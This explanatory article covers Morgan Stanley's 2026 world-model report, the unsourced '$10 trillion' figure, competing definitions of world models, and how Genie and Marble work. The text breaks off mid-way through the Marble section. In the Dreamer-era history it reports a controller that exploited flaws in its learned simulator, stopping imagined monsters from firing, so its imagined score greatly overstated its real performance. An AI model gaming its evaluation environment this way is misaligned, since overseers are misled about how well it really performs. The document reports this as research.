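# Morgan Stanley's case for world models and the $10 trillion claim

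## What Morgan Stanley said about world models

In March 2026 a research team at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, led by the analyst Adam Jonas, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is moving beyond language. The team expected the next phase of growth to come from world models, which are learned systems that represent an environment and predict how it will change, usually depending on the action taken. People also repeat a stronger version of the argument, in which the bank announced that gains from language models are peaking and that world models are the next trillion-dollar market, or in one version a $10 trillion opportunity.

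Large language models (LLMs), the systems underneath chatbots and coding agents, learn mainly by predicting text. During training, an LLM is given part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that did come next. After training on enough text, the model can write, translate and program. A world model learns to predict what will happen to a scene, a machine or a place. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, compares this to how a pedestrian about to cross a busy street senses, without calculating a trajectory, where an approaching car will be by the time they step off the curb.

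Most of the money investors hope to make from world models is in physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. Morgan Stanley also uses the term "embodied AI", which Jonas (2025) used in *The robots are coming* for robots that move and interact with their surroundings.

Analysts usually state the size of such an opportunity as a total addressable market (TAM), the yearly revenue if every possible customer bought. If a country has 10 million households and a product costs $200 a year, the TAM is $2 billion. If only one household in a hundred buys the product, sales are $20 million, but the TAM is still $2 billion. A TAM is therefore not a sales forecast, although people often repeat it as one.

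### Adam Jonas and the business of bank research

Jonas spent most of his career on cars. According to Morgan Stanley's profile, *Adam Jonas*, he started as an investment banker in Chicago covering industrial companies and carmakers, moved into research, rejoined the firm in 1999 and eventually ran its global car research. Even then he counted AI and robotics among the technologies of car-making. In January 2025, his team argued that robots need visual data the way chatbots need text, as LongPort's *In the era of physical AI, a "visual data competition" will unfold* (2025) reported. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas on why 2027 is the year physical AI* (2026) was calling him a physical AI and robotics strategist by December 2026. The world-model report was one step in a case Jonas had been making for more than a year and continued to make afterwards.

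A bank's equity research department studies companies and industries and publishes forecasts, price targets and share ratings. Its main readers are professional investors such as pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds, which pay for the research directly or through commissions on trades they send to the bank. A report is useful to the bank when investors read it and it leads to conversations, meetings and trades. A report about a big new theme will generally do this better than a report of little change.

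The companies that Morgan Stanley's analysts cover also pay the bank to sell their shares and bonds and to advise on takeovers. Companies like favorable coverage, which creates a conflict of interest. In 2003 US regulators reached a settlement of about $1.4 billion with ten firms, including Morgan Stanley, over charges that banking interests had influenced their research. Rules now bar bankers from supervising analysts or deciding their pay. The separation is visible in Morgan Stanley's *AI's Next Big Leap* (2026), a podcast episode from April. It carried a notice that the host, a member of the bank's sales staff, did not belong to the Research Department and that his views might differ from the department's.

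Analysts still talk to the rest of the bank, and Jonas has said openly that he finds this useful. In the profile he says his day centers on generating ideas and building relationships, and that good ideas may come from a chief executive, a policymaker, a client or the head of one of the bank's other businesses. He was proudest at the time of his work on space, which he called "an industry that doesn't really exist yet", at least for investors in public markets. His team published a long report on it, then held a summit that brought about a dozen private space companies together with some 120 clients.

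World models fit the same pattern. The two start-ups that Jonas's team profiled in March 2026 are private, so most readers could not simply buy their shares, but young companies with more than a billion dollars in backing may one day want a bank to take them public. The incentives therefore favor a large theme, which gives readers more reason to check the size of the claims than their direction, though it is not evidence that the team got anything wrong.

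### What the report contained

The fullest public account is *Top funds in Silicon Valley collectively bet!* (2026), an article published on 23 March by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news outlet. It gives neither the report's title nor its date. But Jonas's team covered AMI Labs, a start-up that came out of stealth in March 2026, so the team must have finished its work between 1 and 23 March.

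In Wallstreetcn's account of Morgan Stanley's argument, LLMs do well at white-collar work such as writing, searching and coding. They begin to struggle when a question depends on three-dimensional space, the passage of time or physical constraints, such as what will happen in the next second or what an action will cause. More text would not fix this, because LLMs have trouble keeping a consistent picture of an environment and reasoning forward from it over long periods.

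A world model is supposed to provide that picture. It has to reproduce what a camera or sensor has observed, predict how the situation will develop, and change that prediction when the action changes. A robot about to push a cup could compare the predicted results of pushing gently and pushing hard. Jonas's team repeatedly called this an "imagination engine". The team also sorted current systems into five kinds, from learned game engines to generators of training data for robots, and expected the boundaries between them to blur.

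As evidence, the team pointed to what companies had already built. Waymo, the self-driving car company, had run billions of miles of virtual tests, which can cover road situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for. According to Wallstreetcn, it ran them with a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a system that generates environments a user can move through. Microsoft had used its Muse model to make a playable version of the 1997 video game *Quake II*. The model predicts each frame from the player's input, without a conventional game engine to draw the picture. The game platform Roblox had described research on generating immersive environments with its own world model and on revising games through plain-language instructions.

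Morgan Stanley's video game analysts, whose framework the report borrowed, were less excited than the *Quake II* example might suggest. They saw two long-term outcomes: established game companies absorb AI into their existing tools, or something new replaces or badly disrupts them. A model can already make a playable world from a sentence, but the analysts saw obstacles to replacement. They thought the problems of computing speed and cost might be solvable, but worried more about latency (the delay between a player's input and the response) and the "meta-systems" around play. They thought the hardest problems might be determinism (the same input always giving the same result), memory, and updates to a finished game.

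The team saw two uses for world models in robotics: generating training data, which is slow and expensive to collect with real machines, and letting a robot simulate a movement before making it. The team cited research in which robots trained on generated data did about as well as those trained on real interaction, though Wallstreetcn does not name the study. The team still expected generated data to supplement real data in the short term rather than replace it.

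The two start-ups in the report have opposite ideas of what a world model should produce. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team founded in 2023, generates three-dimensional worlds that people can view and explore. Its product Marble, released in November 2025, turns text, images, short videos or rough 3D shapes into a persistent environment. Users can then delete or change objects, join several worlds into a larger one, and export the result to the game engines Unreal and Unity. These functions resemble a design tool's, and Marble's demonstrated uses included architecture as well as robot simulation.

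AMI Labs was co-founded by Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. Its models learn by predicting a hidden or future part of a scene. They predict a latent representation of that part, a compact internal code that drops detail the model does not need, rather than the picture itself. The hope is that a system that ignores the exact texture of a table will have more capacity to learn that a cup falls off its edge. Jonas's team could list only possible applications for AMI, including robotics, self-driving cars, video analysis and smart assistants. Both companies had raised more than a billion dollars.

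The report lists many obstacles. An interactive world model performs a rollout, a chain of predictions in which each predicted state is the starting point for the next. Small errors build up until objects move or change shape for no reason, a problem researchers call drift. Genie 3, which the team treated as an advanced system, sustained only a few minutes of continuous interaction. Many models also allow little beyond basic movement, which limits their value even when the images look good. Scenes with several people, vehicles or robots acting at once are much harder than a single camera moving through a room, and DeepMind acknowledges this difficulty for Genie 3. Data from real robots remains scarce. The field also has no agreed way to measure the quality of a long interaction, so developers tend to support their claims with demonstrations and tests on particular tasks.

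Touch is another difficulty. Fingertip force, motor wear, or a slight change in surface friction or joint stickiness can each spoil a skill that worked in simulation. This loss of performance in the real world is called the sim-to-real gap. Despite the report's trillion-dollar reputation, Jonas's team drew a rather cautious conclusion from all these limits. They expected that world models would probably spread first in digital content, where mistakes do little harm and developers can iterate quickly, and only later in industries that need strict physical consistency.

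### Which words are Morgan Stanley's

Wallstreetcn's article directly quotes only one full sentence from Jonas, in which he described AI as going "beyond language", toward models able to "understand, simulate and navigate the physical world". The wording may not be exact, because the English version of the article is evidently a translation from Chinese (it calls LeCun "Yang Likun", a romanization of his Chinese name), and the quotation may have been translated from English into Chinese and back. The idea was also not new, since Axios' *AI's next act* (2025) had used the words "world models that move beyond language" in a headline four months earlier.

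It is less clear that "peaking" is the bank's own word. In the summary at the top of the article, Wallstreetcn writes that the "language dividend" of large models "is reaching its peak". The outlet attributes the idea to Morgan Stanley but does not quote anyone. "Dividend" is a common term in Chinese business writing for the easy gains that a favorable condition brings, as in the "demographic dividend" of a young population. In this sense, the sentence means that the easy gains from language are running out, which is a milder claim than that LLMs have stopped improving. In the body of the article, Wallstreetcn says only that the boundaries of LLMs are getting clearer. The whole bank did not share the view that LLMs were peaking, since ten days earlier Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026*, had described another report in which the bank forecast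 a leap in AI within months.

The origin of the $10 trillion figure is unknown. Wallstreetcn's article contains no estimate of the market for world models. The only sums in it are the funding and valuations of the two start-ups, which are in billions. Searches in English and Chinese turned up no Morgan Stanley document that attaches $10 trillion to world models, and no first use of the figure by anyone else.

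Morgan Stanley produces many figures of about this size, which may have helped the $10 trillion claim persist. Its *As AI Proliferates, What Comes Next?* gives a total addressable market of $40 trillion for AI as a whole. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley sees tokenized assets reaching $10 trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a $10 trillion forecast attributed to the bank, but it was for bonds, funds and other assets recorded on a blockchain. In November the bank's chief executive, Ted Pick, put AI capital spending over the next decade at $10 trillion to $15 trillion, according to the Chinese news item *摩根士丹利CEO：未来十年AI资本支出或达15万亿美元* from 钛媒体. That is spending on data centers and computing, not revenue from world models. When Jonas discussed scale on the bank's podcast around the start of December, he compared robotics and physical AI with total global output, about $120 trillion, as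 24/7 Wall St. reported. He also said that humanoid robots were still a long way from useful work at scale.

The same searches found no second Morgan Stanley report on world models from April 2026. The bank's podcast episode of 28 April, *AI's Next Big Leap*, could easily be mistaken for one, but it was about the accelerating pace of AI breakthroughs in general. A rival bank published a paper on world models on 23 April. Someone who remembers a Wall Street document on the subject from that month may well be thinking of that paper, though this is a guess.

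### The argument as four premises

Whoever first added the trillions, the claim in circulation is clear enough to test. It rests on four premises.

1. **Gains from LLMs are peaking.** The premise could concern what the models can do or what their owners can earn, and a peak in one would not have to mean a peak in the other.
2. **LLMs lack something that acting in the physical world requires.** In Jonas's version, the missing thing is a consistent representation of an environment from which a system can work out what its actions will cause.
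3. **World models can supply it well enough to be useful.** How well that is depends on the job. A game can survive a wall that changes color, while a car needs to know where the wall is.
4. **The resulting market is worth trillions of dollars, and world models will earn a large part of it.** A passenger's fare in a driverless taxi also pays for the car, the electricity and the insurance, so the size of the market and the share that goes to world models are separate questions.

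Lee and Keyserling (2026) made a case similar to Morgan Stanley's in *When AI Learns How the World Works*, published by the Goldman Sachs Global Institute on 23 April 2026. They argued that LLMs complete patterns well but "lack the internal sense of the world those patterns describe". They described a world model as an internal simulator that a system can use repeatedly to predict what will happen if it takes a given action. According to a notice at the end, the paper is not a product of the bank's investment research arm. The same day, Olson (2026) made a similar argument in a Bloomberg column, *ChatGPT and Claude?*, and noted that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent had each released a world model in the previous two weeks.

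The Goldman paper differs in important ways from the popular version of the Morgan Stanley claim. Lee and Keyserling expect future systems to combine LLMs with world models, and they think LLMs alone are still suited to plenty of valuable financial work. They also include models of social life, in which many simulated agents with goals and memories interact, so that a firm can test how competitors or markets might respond to a decision. Jonas's team had listed social dynamics among the unsolved problems. Lee and Keyserling don't estimate a market size. They ask whether forecasts of spending on AI infrastructure are too low because forecasters based them mainly on LLMs, and they expect investment in world models to remain a fraction of total AI spending in the near term.

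## What counts as a world model

Two of the four premises, that LLMs lack something and that world models can supply it, depend on what a world model is. The idea is more than eighty years old, and researchers have long had an exact mathematical version of it, but in recent years they have used the name for several quite different kinds of system. *WorldFoundry* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the field still had no precise definition that everyone shared.

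### From Craik to Dreamer

Accounts of world models usually begin with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people think by running models. An engineer planning a bridge represents it in numbers, calculates with them, and translates the result into a prediction about the bridge. The engineer learns roughly what a test train would have shown, but faster and more cheaply. Craik suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world "and of its own possible actions". It could then try out several actions in the model, pick the best one, and react to situations before they arose.

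Craik counted anything as a model if it worked in the same way as the real process, whether or not it looked like the real thing. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up several oscillations to give the height of the tide. It doesn't learn or take account of anyone's actions, and people still disagree about whether a machine like that should count as a world model.

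Early AI researchers wrote their models by hand. *Business World Model* (2026) recounts that in 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described each available action by the conditions it required and the changes it caused, so that a program could plan by searching through sequences of actions. Writing all this down is impractical for a place as messy as a kitchen, and by 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed neural networks that would learn the model from experience. Making this work at scale from raw images took 28 years, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

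*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a game-playing agent made of three parts. The first compresses each video frame into a latent representation, a list of 32 or 64 numbers depending on the game. The second predicts the next list from the current list, the action, and a running memory of earlier events. The third, the controller, chooses the actions. In a car racing game, the controller had only 867 adjustable numbers, against nearly 4.8 million in the other two parts, so almost everything the agent had learned was in those two parts, its world model. The agent averaged 906 points, where 900 counts as solving the game. When Ha and Schmidhuber cut the controller off from the prediction part, the average fell to 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners.

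In Ha and Schmidhuber's second experiment, the controller learned to dodge fireballs in a scene from the shooter *Doom* without ever practising in the real game. It trained inside an imagined version of the scene, which the prediction part generated step by step. When they moved the controller to the real game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, and it needed 750 to pass.

The imagined game had flaws, however, and a controller can learn to exploit these as easily as the real rules. Some controllers found a way of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing. When Ha and Schmidhuber removed nearly all the randomness from the predictions, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did. The controller lasted 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, fewer than the 210 achieved by moving at random. With a lot of randomness,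 the controller could no longer rely on the model's flaws, and it lasted longer in the real game (1,092 steps) than in the imagined one (918). A high score inside a world model is therefore weak evidence of performance outside it.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed this approach into a series of agents named Dreamer. The first, described in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), predicts future latent representations without generating images, so it can simulate thousands of futures in parallel. It also learns to estimate the reward beyond the last step it predicts, which makes it less biased towards short-term reward. On 20 simulated control tasks, it averaged 823 points after 5 million steps of experience, compared with 786 after 100 million steps for the best agent without a world model.

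A later version of Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch without human examples, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), but it needed to practise in the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside its own predictions. It found diamonds in only 0.7 percent of its hour-long test games, but no agent had found any under those conditions before. The task takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

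Another result from the Dreamer 4 work may matter more for robots. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video but withheld most of the players' key presses. On one measure of image accuracy, a version given the key presses for only 100 hours got 85 percent of the benefit of having them all, and on another it got the full benefit. This suggests that a model could learn most of what it needs from video with no record of anyone's actions, which is most of the video on the internet, and would need only a small amount with the actions recorded.

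### State, observation and action

All these agents fit one mathematical framework, and a robot pushing a cup across a table is enough to explain it.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: where the cup is, how heavy it is, how slippery the table is. An observation is what the robot's sensors pick up, such as a camera image, in which a full cup and an empty one may look the same. An action is something the robot can do, such as a push. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action:

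P(next state | state, action), or in symbols P(s′ | s, a)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule deals in probabilities because the same push does not always move the cup the same distance.

The full framework has the forbidding name of partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations and never the state itself. "Markov" means that the current state already contains everything from the past that matters for the future. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, write a POMDP as a list of seven things. With S standing for the states, it is (S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ):

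- S, A and Ω are the sets of possible states, actions and observations.
- T is the transition rule, P(s′ | s, a).
- O is the observation rule, P(o | s), which gives the chance of each observation in each state.
- R is the reward, a number that measures how well things are going.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to make the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … as large as possible.

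Since the robot cannot see the state, it has to keep a belief, b(s), which is a probability for every state the world might be in. After each action and each new observation o′, it updates the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o′ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts the probability of each state after the action. The term before it raises the probability of the states that fit the new observation. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the cup is full, and that a push moves a full cup 1 cm and an empty one 4 cm. If the robot pushes the cup and the camera shows it move about 4 cm, the robot can be almost sure the cup is empty.

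The physical cup and table follow the real transition rule. In the strict sense, a world model is a learned approximation of that rule, plus some way of estimating the state from observations. Few modern systems keep an explicit table of probabilities. Ha and Schmidhuber's prediction component learned P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), where z is the compressed frame, a is the action, h is the running memory and t is the time step. The prediction depends on the past through z and h, so together they serve as the belief.

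A world model in this sense predicts the consequence of an action, while a separate policy uses the history of observations and actions to choose the next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats these as different prediction problems on the same data, with the policy predicting the action from the situation. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains a practical advantage of keeping them separate. Because the world model's transition rule contains no goal, a robot that has learned how cups slide can use the same knowledge to bring a cup to the edge of a table or to keep it away.

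### Planning by rollout

A program that has a transition rule can use it to plan in five steps:

1. Estimate the current state.
2. Propose several sequences of actions.
3. Roll each sequence forward, feeding each predicted state back into the rule to get the next one.
4. Score the predicted results against the goal.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, look at what happened, and start again.

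Engineers call this model predictive control. The Dreamer agents instead use their rollouts beforehand to train a policy on imagined futures, and that policy can then act immediately without comparing alternatives.

Suppose a robot has to push an empty cup to within 3 cm of the edge of a table without dropping it. The cup starts 10 cm from the edge, and each push moves it 4 cm closer. One push would leave it 6 cm from the edge, which is too far. Two would leave it 2 cm from the edge, and three would send it over. With a correct model, the robot chooses two pushes.

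Now suppose the model has learned that a push moves the cup 3.3 cm.

| Number of pushes | What would really happen | What the faulty model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 cm from the edge | 6.7 cm from the edge |
| 2 | 2 cm from the edge | 3.4 cm from the edge |
| 3 | The cup falls | 0.1 cm from the edge |

In the faulty model, two pushes just miss the target and three just reach it. The robot chooses three and breaks the cup. The error of 0.7 cm per push added up to 2.1 cm over the rollout.

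An error in the other direction would have been harmless. If the model predicted 4.9 cm per push, the predicted position after two pushes would be 0.2 cm from the edge, and the robot would still correctly choose two. Any prediction from 3.5 cm up to just under 5 cm leads to the right choice. The larger error of 0.9 cm doesn't change the robot's choice, while the smaller one makes it push the cup off the edge, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* judges a model's error by its effect on planning and not by its statistical fit.

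Looking again after every push also helps a lot. The faulty model predicts that the first push will leave the cup at 6.7 cm, but the robot looks and sees it at 6 cm. From there, the model predicts that a second push will leave the cup at 2.7 cm, so the robot pushes again. The cup ends up at 2 cm, which is close enough, and the robot stops. If the robot had made all its planned pushes without looking, the same model would have led it to break the cup. But feedback only works if the robot looks before it makes a mistake it can't undo, and a controller that trains entirely inside the model never sees the real cup during training.

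When outcomes are uncertain, the best action also depends on how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose nine pushes in ten move the cup 4 cm and one in ten, on a slick patch, moves it 7 cm. From 6 cm away, another push has a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of dropping the cup. If a broken cup is more than nine times as bad as a success is good, the robot should leave the cup where it is. Otherwise, it should push. This scoring is separate from the world model, which is the same in both cases.

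Chu and colleagues turn these points into a standard. They call a system that predicts one step ahead a predictor, and they call it a simulator only if it also passes three tests. Its predictions must stay usable over many steps, change in the right direction when the action changes, and obey the rules of the domain, so that a cup does not pass through the table. A system can pass one test and fail another. For instance, a model might produce the same smooth, believable film of the cup however hard the robot pushes.

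### Li's renderers, simulators and planners

In the World Labs essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, published on 3 June 2026, Fei-Fei Li called "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". Her examples are a video model that generates gorgeous but physically impossible flames, a language model that improvises a game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion accurately.

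Li's remedy was to return to the POMDP and ask which part of it a system outputs.

A renderer outputs observations, mostly pixels for people to look at, and its makers care most about how they look. Li describes a drone shot over a city in which every building looks flawless but would fall apart if the viewer tried to drive through the streets below.

A simulator outputs state, meaning the shapes, positions and physical behavior of objects, in a form that an architect can measure or a robot's training program can compute with.

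A planner outputs actions. It takes an observation and a goal and returns what the robot should do next.

Li also uses a cup to explain this. A renderer draws it from any angle, a simulator works out what happens when someone pushes it, and a planner guides the hand that picks it up.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) matches Li's three types to the mathematics. The renderer approximates the observation rule, the simulator approximates the transition rule, and the planner chooses the action. If this mapping is right, only Li's simulator is a world model in the strict sense. A planner may use a world model, but it can also be a policy with no transition rule. Renderers are harder to classify because some generate each new frame in response to a user's commands. Those must have learned something about what actions do, even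 if nobody can read a state out of them.

The Shanghai team's main objection is that Li sorts systems by their outputs without specifying what is inside them. One internal model could in principle produce pixels, states and actions, depending on the request. Li would partly agree, since her essay describes the three types as projections of a single understanding and predicts that one model will eventually do all three jobs.

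Li also had a commercial interest in how people defined the three categories. In her essay, she calls the simulator the most consequential of them and presents Marble, the World Labs product, as the company's first move into simulation. (World Labs announced in September that it was joining the chipmaker AMD, according to its *Research & Insights* page.) Yet *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief that Li co-wrote a month later, in July, gives Marble as an example of a renderer. Both labels are defensible, because Marble produces views to look at as well as solid surfaces that a physics engine can use. But other people will struggle to classify their products if even Li has classified hers in two ways.

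### Four hard cases

A text-to-video generator turns a sentence into a clip but does not take actions as input. It has learned what tends to follow what, but users cannot use it to find out what would happen if they did something else. Zhu's definition includes it because it covers passive models that learn from observation alone, and Li would call it a renderer. *OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes text-to-video and requires a system to perceive its surroundings, simulate the effects of actions and remember over long periods. A survey also titled *World Models* (2026) proposes splitting the label into "predictive world models", which forecast the results of actions, and "generative world simulators", which produce realistic images or sound without necessarily allowing control.

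The case for excluding a passive generator is that a model can learn different things from watching than from acting. A model trained on street scenes will learn that open umbrellas go with rain, which is fine for predicting what an observer will see. But a model that can't distinguish seeing an open umbrella from opening one might predict that opening an umbrella will make it rain. The best reply is the Dreamer 4 result. If a model trained on thousands of hours of video can learn what actions do from 100 hours of recorded key presses, then a passive generator may already have most of what a world model needs, though it would still have to learn what actions do before a robot could plan with it.

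A hand-written physics engine has the opposite problem. Given the cup's position and a push, it computes where the cup goes, so it satisfies the transition rule better than most learned systems do. It fits Craik's and Li's definitions, and the planners of 1971 worked with hand-written models. But Zhu requires a learned representation, and Chu and colleagues want a system that is learned at least in part. Whether learning should matter depends on the purpose. For a robot that only needs to predict where the cup will go, it makes no difference whether the rule was learned or written by hand. For someone estimating the value of a new technology, it matters a lot, because companies have sold hand-written simulation for decades. Zhang and colleagues explain that the new prospect is learning an environment from data instead of building it by hand, which is slow, specialist work.

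Some weather models are learned, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which forecasts the global atmosphere by rollout. Forecasters can't act on the weather, so GraphCast's predictions don't depend on actions. The Shanghai team classes it as a simulator but not as an "agentic" world model, because it never chooses an intervention. Chu and colleagues test whether predictions respond to changes in either actions or starting conditions, and they say outright that a weather model can be a simulator without a planner. Zeng and colleagues' definition requires action-conditioned simulation, so it would exclude GraphCast. Craik would presumably have included it, as he did the tide predictor.

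The last case is a robot controller that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands, without predicting anything. Mathematically, it is a policy, so the strict definition excludes it. Li's definition admits it as a planner. Zeng and colleagues also count this kind of control, including systems that output actions directly, among the abilities a world model must support. Their definition therefore allows this controller but excludes a video generator, even though only the video generator predicts.

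There is a serious argument that the controller counts as a world model. It probably has to track the cup's position to push it well, and Zhu notes that a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) looks for world models in a system's internal activity rather than its behavior. One of its examples is the place cells in a rat's brain, which the rat needs to find its way around. On that view, a controller might qualify if researchers could read the cup's position from the controller's internal activity. Whether an LLM contains a world model is largely the same question.

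The problem is that almost anything then qualifies. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby titled a 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and someone who took that literally could call a thermostat a world model. The strict definition gives a more useful test, which is whether the system can predict the result of an action that nobody intends to take. The controller fails this test because it only selects the push it would make and can't predict what a terrible push would do.

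### How a loose term affects a forecast

Some definitions are looser still. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) defines world modeling as anything between an agent and the real environment that gives the agent feedback more easily than the environment would, including looking up similar past situations and checking whether a plan is safe to run. That may be a sensible way to design agents, but it makes the limits of the market for world models very hard to define.

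Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in 2035 companies sell $100 billion of video generators, $50 billion of hand-written simulation, $200 billion of robot control software that never predicts, and $20 billion of learned models that predict the results of actions. The market for world models would be $20 billion under the strict definition and $370 billion under Li's. Whether a forecast of $300 billion had succeeded would depend on the definition, even if everyone agreed on the sales.

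Li's essay supports its case for simulation with Nvidia's estimate that its Omniverse platform has an addressable market of more than a trillion dollars in areas such as factories, warehouses and supply chains. But Zhang and colleagues give Omniverse as their example of conventional simulation, the mature kind that world models are supposed to improve on. Fortune (2026), reporting on Li's essay, described renderers as the most commercially viable type of world model, but many renderers are video generators of the kind that the stricter definitions exclude. Their makers could also add a few controls to an existing product and call it a world model, which would enlarge the market without adding any customers.

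Morgan Stanley's team requires that a world model's predictions change with the action, which rules out passive video generators and partly avoids the problem. The $10 trillion figure in circulation comes with no definition. To make it checkable, someone would have to list the products that count and say whether a robot that contains a world model counts at its full price or only for the software.

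The loose term also makes it easy to use evidence about one kind of system to support claims about another. Chu and colleagues point out that a computer vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a researcher who trains agents asks whether it helps the agents perform better. Both can report strong progress on world models, but their results may be unrelated. A perfect-looking film of a cup sliding across a table doesn't show that a robot could use the same model to decide when to stop pushing.

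## How the five kinds of world model work

Morgan Stanley's team sorted world models into five kinds, mainly by their output. According to Wallstreetcn, these are interactive worlds that respond to a player (Google DeepMind's Genie), consistent 3D scenes (World Labs' Marble), abstract predictions without images (Meta's V-JEPA and the work of AMI Labs), predicted video (Wayve's GAIA and NVIDIA's Cosmos Predict), and simulator output made to look real (NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer). Several of these products have newer versions than the ones the team wrote about in March 2026.

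### Genie: worlds that respond to a player

A Genie user describes a scene or supplies a picture, then steers through it as the model generates each frame. Training such a model requires examples of what each action does. The internet has plenty of gameplay video, but almost none of it records which buttons the players pressed.

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, the paper on the first version, got round this by having the model work out a set of buttons for itself. They trained two networks together. The encoder sees the frames so far and also the next frame, and produces a short code. The decoder sees the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, and has to draw it:

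ãₜ = E(x₁, …, xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(x₁, …, xₜ, ã₁, …, ãₜ)

Here x is a frame, ã is the code (a "latent action"), and the hat marks a prediction. With a long enough code, the encoder could pass along the whole next frame. Bruce and colleagues allowed only eight codes, so each has to carry whatever helps the decoder most. In a platform game, the decoder can predict most of the background from earlier frames, but not whether the player ran, jumped or stood still. The codes end up working like eight buttons, though nobody labelled them.

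The team filtered 55 million clips of two-dimensional platform games down to 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours, for training. Each frame was 160 by 90 pixels. A separate network, the tokenizer, learned to compress the frames into tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, much as a language model breaks text into fragments of words. The largest part of the system, with 10.1 billion of the 10.7 billion adjustable numbers, then learned to predict the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and the latent actions, using the same training objective as LLMs.

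Playing works like this:

1. The tokenizer turns a starting picture into tokens.
2. The player picks a number from 0 to 7.
3. The model fills in the next frame's tokens, in 25 passes.
4. A decoder turns the tokens into a picture.
5. The new tokens join the history, and the player picks another number.

At first the player doesn't know what each number does, but Bruce and colleagues found that each had a consistent effect across scenes. They compared the experience to learning the buttons on a new controller. To measure control, they generated each clip twice, once with latent actions inferred from the real video and once with random ones, and compared how closely each version matched the real video. A larger gap meant the actions had more effect on the video, and a model whose output didn't depend on the actions would score zero, however good its images looked.

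Oh points out that latent actions have a limitation for robotics because they are abstract factors that influence how a scene develops and don't correspond to physical actions. A robot's motors need commands in degrees or newtons, so someone still has to map latent actions to these commands. Dreamer 4's success with 100 hours of recorded key presses suggests that this may not take much data.

Genie 2, released in December 2024, moved to three-dimensional scenes that a person or an AI agent could play with a keyboard and mouse (Google DeepMind, 2024). Genie 3 was the first version to run in real time, at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain that this is hard because, when a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it drew 1,440 frames earlier, and it has to do this several times a second as new commands arrive. The system doesn't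 store objects such as temples or trees. They stay in place only because the model draws them the same way each time, and its visual memory reached back about a minute.

Google announced the current version, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*) and opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It adds sound and builds on Gemini Omni, a Google model that keeps its scenes close to how real things look and behave. A second Gemini model breaks complicated requests into steps, monitors the scene as Genie draws it, and revises the steps if the user interferes (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

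The drawback of this design is a lack of permanence. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page says that objects can shift or drift, especially in longer sessions or after several complicated edits. It lists about a minute of continuous interaction, while the Genie 3 announcement listed a few minutes. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit for Genie 3, which is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's figures. Genie 4 is more realistic than Genie 3 and accepts more kinds of commands, but its sessions are not longer.

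Its commands are also coarse. In DeepMind's robotics demonstration, a language model writes a detailed plan for a task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a text caption. The caption "push the cup gently" may produce a convincing video of a gentle push, but a robot choosing between two slightly different forces needs a model that takes force as an input.

### Marble: worlds that stay put

Marble builds a place and stores it. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) explains that the most faithful version of the scene is a set of Gaussian splats, which are semitransparent particles. Each splat has a position, a size and shape, a color and an opacity. To work out the color of one pixel, a computer takes the splats along the line of sight and blends them from front to back:

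C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

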